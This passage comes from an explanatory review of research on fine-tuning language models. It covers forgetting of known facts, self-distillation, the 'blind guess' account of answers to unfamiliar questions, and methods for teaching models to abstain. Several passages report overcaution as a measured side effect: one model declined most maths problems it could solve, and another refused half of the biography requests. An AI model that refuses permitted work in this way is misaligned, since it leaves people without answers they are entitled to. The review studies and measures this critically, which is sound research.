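| Same task | 100% | 26% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 19% |
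| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 17% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 6% |

Asking whether the birth year is an even number changes the question's meaning but keeps almost all its words, and performance fell far more on such questions than on paraphrases. This matters for Kaplan and colleagues' experiment because "Bergadena" both looks like a place name and shares pieces of spelling with real ones. Their results don't show which resemblance causes the damage.

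The two accounts may describe parts of one process. Kaplan and colleagues kept the attention layers' parameters fixed and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The 1.5B model forgot as much as in ordinary training, so forgetting does not require changes to the attention parameters. Attention could still weaken, because it also depends on activations that the feed-forward layers alter.

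### Lost facts that come back

KnownPatch restored answers about people who were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must still have stored those facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where lost facts return even when the training data contains no known facts.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group's details came from a separate list, so no hometown, for example, appeared in both groups. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. When the new people's details came from both lists, recall declined only slowly and steadily.

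Palit and colleagues also explain this with an associative memory. Questions of the same form have keys that share a component. If all the new answers come from one list, the early training steps push every subject's answer towards that list. This common shift hides the first group's facts but leaves their positions relative to one another almost unchanged. The model also rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one subject from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs that part to answer correctly, so training reverses the shift. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When they subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

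Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model. When they taught it random facts about invented people, its recall of real facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, recall did not recover. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shift kept helping the model with the new facts, and training never reversed it. They then removed the largest single direction of change from each of the model's weight updates, which restored most of the lost facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also made the model worse at the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on those, the edited one recalled more old facts.

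When accuracy falls, some facts may thus be hidden and others damaged. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between pairs of held-out places changed by about 0.07 on average. The same shift in every place would have left these similarities nearly unchanged, so at least some of the forgetting probably came from changes to individual facts.

### Training only part of the model

A developer who wants to teach a model a task or a style and doesn't need it to learn new facts can freeze (leave unchanged) most of its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same mixture of known and unknown facts as before.

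| Parameters trained | Unknown training facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (gate and up) | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all the old ones. Across the choices of which parameters to train, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. Freezing parameters seems to protect old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it is no use when the purpose of training is to teach new facts.

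Which parameters to freeze also depends on the model. In the 7B and 8B models, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the four sets of weights within attention to get the same protection.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while limiting the change in its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model, now the "student", on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

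Loss = −log(student's probability for the training answer) + λ × τ² × KL(teacher, student)

KL(teacher, student) = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are identical for every token. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *τ* is a temperature applied to both models' probabilities before they are compared. Kaplan and colleagues used *λ* = 1 and *τ* = 0.5, and averaged the loss over the tokens of the training examples.

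A student can learn a fact its teacher doesn't know. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 2% chance of being in Greece, 40% for Italy and 30% for Spain. If both *λ* and *τ* are 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's probabilities and 100% for Greece, which is 51% for Greece, 20% for Italy and 15% for Spain. The student answers "Greece" but keeps the teacher's ranking of the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning would push Greece towards 100%. A temperature of 0.5 favours the new answer slightly more. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their loss implies that the student should give new facts a much lower token probability than an ordinary fine-tuned model would.

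With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points with ordinary training, and the student learned almost as many new facts. In the 7B and 8B models, accuracy on held-out facts settled at about 95%, so self-distillation prevented roughly 80% of the forgetting. The drift in activations for held-out places stayed near 0.05 even when the new places had name-like names.

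Kaplan and colleagues compared this with methods that limit changes to the model's parameters. The table shows results for each method's best setting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that seem most important for known facts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Method | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts |
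|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the saved copy's parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Stronger penalties on changing the parameters preserved more old facts but made the model learn fewer new ones. With a much stronger penalty, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

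The associative memory suggests why. The size of a change to the parameters is the same whether or not the new subject resembles Milan, so a penalty on size can't target the changes that would damage the fact about Milan. A penalty on output probabilities acts directly on the relative probabilities of Italy and Greece. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. The model lost about 3 points on held-out facts when these were the teacher's most probable tokens, and about 10 when they were random, as it did with no penalty.

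Marek and colleagues apply a similar penalty to text that the original model generates, rather than to the new training examples. Their method doesn't need a list of known facts or access to the pre-training data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

### Instruction data and harder cases

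Kaplan and colleagues also tried their remedies on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples and tested it on 229 facts it knew before the training. They had another model judge how often Qwen's replies to new instructions were better than reference replies.

| Training | Replies preferred | Known facts, final accuracy | Change from before training |
|---|---|---|---|
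| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Both remedies preserved more facts than ordinary training, and self-distillation did so with no sign of worse replies. But the effects are small. A fall of 2.6 points is six facts out of 229, and repeated judgements of the same untrained model varied by a point or two. With ordinary training, the model scored 86.9% on known facts after three epochs and 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping one epoch earlier would therefore have avoided most of the loss, although Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch because the fully trained models gave their best replies then.

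Dang and colleagues found the same link between attention and forgetting, and the same benefit from KnownPatch, in a model with 32 billion parameters. The rest of their evidence comes from three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave short answers about four kinds of fact. The researchers didn't test biographies or other long answers, in which one wrong fact can lead to more.

Some other forms of distillation preserve old abilities but interfere more with new learning. In an earlier method called SDFT, the teacher is the model itself with the correct response in its prompt, and the student trains on its own responses. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) used SDFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B to call software tools. Average accuracy on five general tests stayed at 66.0%, but accuracy on the new task fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning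 raised accuracy on the new task to 66.0% but lowered the general average to 64.0%. Zhu and colleagues think SDFT struggles in unfamiliar fields because the student's early responses are often wrong, which makes the teacher's guidance unreliable. Their own version, which trains on the correct responses instead, reached 67.0% on the new task and 64.8% on the general tests.

A student model can also learn facts more slowly when its teacher lacks them. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student to imitate larger, fine-tuned models during a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The student became better at reasoning but learned facts more slowly than with ordinary training. Its teachers were also uncertain about most of the facts it still lacked, and for the most uncertain of these,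 imitation roughly halved the push towards the right answer. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher also lacks the new facts. Their student took somewhat longer to learn them than an ordinary fine-tuned model, and considerably longer when they raised *λ* to 1.5.

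## What decides the answer a model gives when it does not know?

When a fine-tuned language model can't answer a question, its reply tends to resemble the training answers to other questions it couldn't answer. Kang and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it by changing those training answers. Their explanation applies to questions whose answers the model never knew. Interference between similar facts explains new errors on questions the model used to answer correctly.

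### A guess that ignores the question

Supervised fine-tuning can easily raise the probability of the training answer to a familiar question, because pre-training has already linked the two. For an unfamiliar question the link is missing, and the model can create it only by memorising that example. The model can reduce the training loss more easily by learning what kinds of answer generally go with unfamiliar questions.

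Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess". It is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

P(blind guess) = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *L* is the loss, and *sᵢ* is the training signal for example *i*, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a scoring rule in reinforcement learning. Because all the unfamiliar examples share one distribution, it can depend on the training signals but not on what any particular question asks. The hypothesis is that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it when given a new unfamiliar question.

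With the logarithmic loss used in supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. Suppose these examples are four-option multiple-choice questions, and the target is B for half of them and C for the other half. Giving B and C 50% each results in an average loss of 0.69, while giving all four options 25% each results in 1.39. Giving B 100% makes the average loss infinite, because C then has zero probability when it is the target.

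Simpler neural networks have a similar tendency. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards the single prediction that would best fit the training data if the network gave it for every input. In the networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on fixed numbers inside the network, which by themselves produced a prediction close to that constant one. The pattern failed in some cases, including on inputs altered to fool the network.

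In those networks, the fallback reflected all the training data. A pre-trained language model can already handle the familiar examples, so only the unfamiliar ones should shape its fallback. The later work on language models examined their outputs rather than their activations, so the mechanism may differ.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times, changing only how they labelled the training examples. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and half of the training questions were unfamiliar.

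One model was trained on questions whose target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second model's training set had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, regardless of which letter was correct.

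Any model that lacks the answer might spread its probability evenly, so the drift towards 25% is weak evidence by itself. The drift towards B and C is much stronger evidence, since nothing in the test questions favoured those letters. It also shows how training data can make a model overconfident. If all four letters are equally likely to be correct, a model that gives B and C 50% each on questions it knows nothing about will be right only 25% of the time.

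Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, where a question counted as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong. They compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

- When every question had its correct answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the answer, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
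- When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen questions, how often the model said it did not vary with familiarity.

The control with random labels shows that the model learns to abstain selectively only when the "I don't know" labels coincide with what it doesn't know. The number of such labels can't explain the effect. Since the questions all came from the same source and had the same form, the control also suggests that the model has some internal signal of familiarity that fine-tuning can link to a reply. The TriviaQA experiments gave similar results with another model, Mistral 7B.

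The formula is a simplification. A model that doesn't know where a town is will usually name a place, so its guess reflects at least the type of question. Kang and colleagues also note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

The account also assumes that the model can't easily fit the unfamiliar examples one by one. With enough training it can, and its guesses may then change. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on biographies. At first it gave the blind guess for unseen people, but it became overconfident about them once it began to memorise individuals. A briefly fine-tuned model may therefore be more likely to give the blind guess than one that has memorised its training data.

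### When a guess pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever behaviour earns the highest average score on unfamiliar questions, so it depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns *r* points, a wrong answer loses *w* points and abstaining earns *a* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Answering pays better than abstaining if

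pr − (1 − p)w > a

which rearranges to

p > (a + w) ÷ (r + w)

If a right answer scores +2, a wrong one scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 60%. If abstaining also scores −3, that threshold falls to zero.

The threshold applies to each question separately, but a model that can't tell which of its unfamiliar questions it is more likely to get right needs only one policy for all of them. A random guess on a question with four options earns 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.75 points on average, so the best policy is to guess if abstaining earns −3 and to abstain if abstaining earns 0.

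Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately under two scoring rules, one that deducted 3 points for abstaining and one that deducted nothing. They used MMLU, with a fifth option for abstaining, and TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model produces, so they started from models already trained to abstain on 40–50% of questions. On familiar questions, models trained under either rule favoured the correct answer. As questions became less familiar, the models penalised for abstaining guessed more often, while the others abstained more often.

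### The same test on newer models

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Under both scoring rules, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. Abstaining lost 1 point under the first rule and scored 0 under the second, so the confidence threshold for answering was zero under the first and 50% under the second.

Their training method samples a group of replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and several wrong answers. If abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, all the replies score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If abstaining scores 0, "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. When a group has more right answers than wrong ones, the average is above 0, so "I don't know" becomes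 less likely. The effect reverses when half of the attempted answers are right, which matches the 50% threshold.

Wei and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, both with the correct answers and with "I don't know" for any question that the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. They trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on that and three others. These are the average percentages when the models had no documents to consult:

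| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
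| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The results agree with those from Llama 2. The models almost stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers than before when training never favoured abstaining. When training favoured it on unknown questions, they abstained often.

Two of the trained Llama models abstained about equally often, but the one trained by reinforcement learning gave 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the one trained on "I don't know" labels, so its abstentions were better placed. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the untrained Llama model solved 83.0%. After supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 84.6%. A fallback reply can spread to questions the model could have answered if they differ enough from the training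 questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists both excessive caution and continued fabrication as known risks of fine-tuning models to abstain.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining in a test where Llama answered CRAG questions with retrieved documents in its prompt. The thresholds come from the formula above.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
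|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the thresholds precisely. At the 75% threshold, it was right on 76% of the questions it attempted. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%, its accuracy should have been clearly higher than 75%, because some of its answers would have been nearly certain. The scoring rule sets how much confidence an answer needs, but the model also has to estimate its confidence well.

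If a model didn't know the answer to a question before training, giving it extra points for abstaining on that question helped only when abstaining otherwise lost a point. When abstaining already scored 0, the extra points made the balance of right and wrong answers slightly worse. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the model's knowledge changes during training, while the list of unknown questions stays fixed.

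A scoring rule's full effect can take time to appear. In *KnowRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at first declined more questions, even when declining earned no reward, because wrong answers carried a penalty. It later learned that guessing scored better than taking the penalty for declining. A short training run could therefore be misleading about a rule's eventual effect.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also remove a model's tendency to abstain on factual questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition problems, giving 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting with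 1, and the solver must find that number from the average of the rest. The unanswerable version omits "starting with 1", so the number can't be determined.

This table shows how often the models declined unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Ordinary maths training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
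| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 70% |

Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by a few points, and by 3 to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. The models' responses to factual questions also changed, even though the training contained only maths. But Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on maths, so the models might also have declined factual questions they could answer. A question with no answer also differs from one whose answer the model does not know.

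### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

In long replies such as biographies, a model can usually get some of the details right, so "I don't know" would leave out too much. Supervised training would need example answers that keep those details and omit the rest. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply, but producing that score by checking every claim against outside sources is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score.

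Kang and colleagues found that a reward model that lacks knowledge falls back on a blind guess in the same way. They trained reward models to predict 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the answers in the familiar training examples were right. When all the answers in the unfamiliar examples were right, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar test answers, including wrong ones. When they were all wrong, it gave low scores, including to right ones.

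A reward model does more harm when it scores a false claim as true than when it scores a true claim as false. Suppose each true claim in a biography earns 2 points and each false one loses 3. A biography with three true claims earns 6 points, and adding an invented claim should lower the score to 3. If the reward model scores the invented claim as true, the total rises to 8, so training encourages the language model to invent more. If the reward model scores a true claim as false, training encourages the language model to leave it out, which makes the biography less informative but not less accurate.

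A reward model can overrate unfamiliar claims when its training data comes from a more knowledgeable model. For experiments on biographies and plots of books and films, Kang and colleagues built a standard reward model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on replies from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 can state facts that Llama 2 doesn't know, so a reward model trained this way may learn that unfamiliar claims are often true.

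They built what they call a conservative reward model from Llama 2's own replies. When Llama 2 lacks knowledge about a subject, its claims tend to be false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model to write biographies or plots.
2. Sample replies from it.
3. Label the claims in these replies as true or false. Kang and colleagues used FActScore, an automated system that splits a reply into claims and checks each one against retrieved text.
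4. Train the reward model on the labelled replies.

Each reward model learned from 10,000 labelled examples for each task, far fewer than reinforcement learning would need if FActScore scored every reply directly. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores and the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used each to train Llama 2 7B, with these results on new subjects:

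| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The improvement came from fewer false claims. The number of true claims was about the same as with the standard reward model, and at least as high as with supervised fine-tuning alone. For example, after supervised fine-tuning the model described *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, as the story of a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it described the show as "a series of short films featuring puppets", which is vaguer and has only one error.

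The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of conservative scoring. The conservative reward model was trained on replies much like those it later scored, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's replies, which may differ in style as well as in knowledge. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final results, so any errors it made would affect both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related method for Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled eight replies to each question from the pre-trained model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The confirmed and refuted claims became training data for a reward model. The confirmed claims also became a checklist for each question, and the model earned points for covering it:

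Recall reward = items stated correctly ÷ all items on the checklist

The recall reward discourages a model from avoiding errors by saying very little. A reply that states two of ten checklist facts and nothing false is accurate, but its recall reward is only 0.2. Across several tests, the combined method gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. Rewards based on FActScore alone made replies more accurate but less complete.

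### Wrong answers with other causes

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model may still choose Einstein because training text so often links him with relativity.

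On 2,925 questions that asked only for a name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues conclude that a frequent association can outweigh the detail that decides the answer. The blind-guess formula leaves out the wording of the question, which strongly affects such errors. They aren't counterexamples to the formula, though, because the models had learned the facts and had to choose one of two names.

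A model's fallback depends on more than its fine-tuning data. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repeated text, degenerate text and hallucination as different fallbacks for a model that lacks knowledge, and finds that larger models produce the more complex ones. Fine-tuning probably redirects an existing tendency rather than creating one.

Very little training may be enough to change a model's fallback answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on one unanswerable question, with no labelled answer, and this changed when the model abstained. A frozen copy of the model received a two-sentence instruction to abstain, and the trained model learned to match the copy's token probabilities without the instruction. The paper suggests that the model's activations already indicated when a question lacked necessary information, and that training connected this signal to the decision to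 answer. One example can't teach a model the typical answers to a large group of unfamiliar questions, so a fallback can also change in ways that the blind-guess formula doesn't describe.

### Facts never known and facts once known

The blind-guess account doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence for interference, because the two concern different questions. Kaplan and colleagues argued against a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, but they tested for it only on facts the model already knew. Kang and colleagues predict that a model falls back on a blind guess only when it can't answer the question. In their TriviaQA experiment, the model that learned to guess on unfamiliar questions still answered most of the familiar ones correctly.

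Suppose a model learns that Bergadena and many other invented places are in various countries, and a user then asks it about Milan and about Benedict, a place it doesn't know. Under the interference explanation, the model may now put Milan in the wrong country. Under the blind-guess explanation, it will name some location for Benedict instead of saying "I don't know", because every unfamiliar place in its training data came with a location. An experiment that tests only familiar places like Milan can't show whether the prediction about Benedict is right. Kaplan and colleagues say the explanations they compare are not mutually exclusive.

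Changing the training answers to "I don't know" can help with both kinds of error, for different reasons. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model abstained often, which the blind guess can explain. Longer training also no longer reduced its accuracy, which interference can explain, since the model had no new facts to store.

Other remedies may address only one kind of problem. Early stopping protects facts the model has already learned but doesn't train it to abstain. Self-distillation probably has the same limitation, because if the teacher guesses at answers it hasn't learned, its outputs don't train the student to abstain.

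## Can fine-tuning answers be rewritten to stay within what the model knows?

A fine-tuning answer teaches a model how to respond, including how much detail to give and how to set out an explanation, but it also trains the model to state particular facts, some of which it may not have learned in pre-training. Several research groups have tried to teach the way of responding without the unfamiliar facts by rewriting the answers to leave out claims the pre-trained model could not have made. Self-distillation, which Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, changes the training loss rather than the answers. In one comparison, rewriting cut a small model's false claims about people by more than three-quarters, but it also halved the number of true ones.

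### Early versions

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) kept the original answers and added a note to each. They had the pre-trained model answer every training question once, then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on these answers. The 7B model refused 99% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. These questions had no right answer, so the figures don't measure how often the model would refuse questions it could answer.

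R-Tuning leaves the unknown facts in the training answers, so the model still learns to state them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the training answers with the model's own. In an initial pilot study, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, first from memory and then using retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the share of correct claims from 39% to 55%. But a model fine-tuned on the biographies written with retrieval was slightly less accurate than one fine-tuned on those written from memory (35.7% against 37.9%).

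The harm was greater with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. When Lin and colleagues marked the retrieval-based biographies as preferred over the model's own, accuracy fell to 23.5%. Accurate training answers can therefore make a model less accurate if they contain facts it doesn't know.

FLAME has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from its own answers to prompts that call for facts and from human answers to other prompts, such as requests for stories. After this stage, 49.5% of the claims in Llama 2 70B's biographies were correct, compared with 44.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model followed instructions about as well. The average biography had 20 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, compared with 21 correct and 27 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage is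 DPO, with some of the preference pairs chosen for accuracy. After both stages, 47.9% of claims were correct, compared with 42.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and DPO.

### Four ways to choose which claims stay

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared the first stage of FLAME with three other methods. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. Only the answers differed between methods.

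FLAME assumes a model knows whatever it writes, but the model's answers can contain false claims. Becker and colleagues' first new method, Evidence Rewrite, checks for false claims. The pre-trained model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims, compares each with Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the claims the passages support.

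UNIT-cut is the method that Wu and colleagues used to remove the most uncertain quarter of claims from human answers. It measures uncertainty with claim-conditioned probability, which compares each token with the alternatives the model considered likely:

score of a token = probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − product of its tokens' scores

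As an invented example, suppose an answer states that a bridge opened in 1932. After "The bridge opened in", the model assigns 30% probability to "1932", 20% to other years and 50% to place names. The measure excludes the place names because they don't contradict the date, so the score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The ordinary token probability of 0.3 would understate the model's confidence in the year. UNIT-cut always removes a quarter of the claims, however much the model knows.

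### Recall Rewrite step by step

Becker and colleagues' second new method, Recall Rewrite, also starts from the human answer, but it tests each claim by questioning the pre-trained model:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims, including unstated knowledge that the answer relies on, such as the three-line form of a haiku. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that should not give away the answer.
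3. The pre-trained model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer states the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim stays if at least two questions received an answer that states it, and no more than two received an answer that contradicts it.
6. GPT-5 mini removes the other claims with as few changes as possible. If too little remains, it replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

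One human answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. For two questions, both of the model's answers stated the claim. For the other three, one answer stated it and the other named the wrong city. The claim met the first condition, with five questions when only two were required. It failed the second because three questions had a contradictory answer, and the rule allows at most two.

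This was probably a mistake. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, and another claim in the same answer already covered the city. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed the test because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

In other cases the rule worked as intended. For example, it removed the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because all ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined.

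The rule removed 21% of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 of the 3,467 answers it processed into refusals. For a fifth of the removed claims, none of the ten answers contradicted the claim. Some of these removals happened because GPT-5 mini judged the answers strictly. For example, it didn't accept "a language model" as an answer about large language models.

The label "known" is stricter here than in SliCK, where one right answer in 170 is enough. Applying the method to the whole dataset cost about $44, but developers often fine-tune on far larger datasets.

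### What happened to true and false claims

Becker and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. This table counts supported claims as true and leaves out claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. The number of false claims is calculated from the other columns.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | Share true | FActScore |
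|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite was the only method that left more true claims than false ones, but with it the model refused half of the requests. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones, so it is better for someone who wants as many true claims as possible. FLAME did no better than the original answers.

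FActScore makes Recall Rewrite look better than it is. It averages the share of true claims over all 500 requests and counts a refusal as 100% true, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points. In the 248 biographies that the model did write, an average of about 52% of the claims are true.

The share of true claims has a similar problem, because a model can raise it by refusing to write about the people it knows least. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models on the 248 people that both wrote about. The ordinary model's biographies averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones (49% true), while the Recall Rewrite model's averaged 10.3 and 8.0 (56% true). So about 12 points of the 20-point rise from 36% to 56% came from leaving out harder subjects, and about 8 came from writing more accurately about the rest.

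The same averages show roughly how much each change cost:

| Change in the model's behaviour | True claims lost | False claims avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing 252 biographies | 1,400 | 5,100 |
| Writing shorter biographies of the other 248 people | 1,100 | 1,900 |

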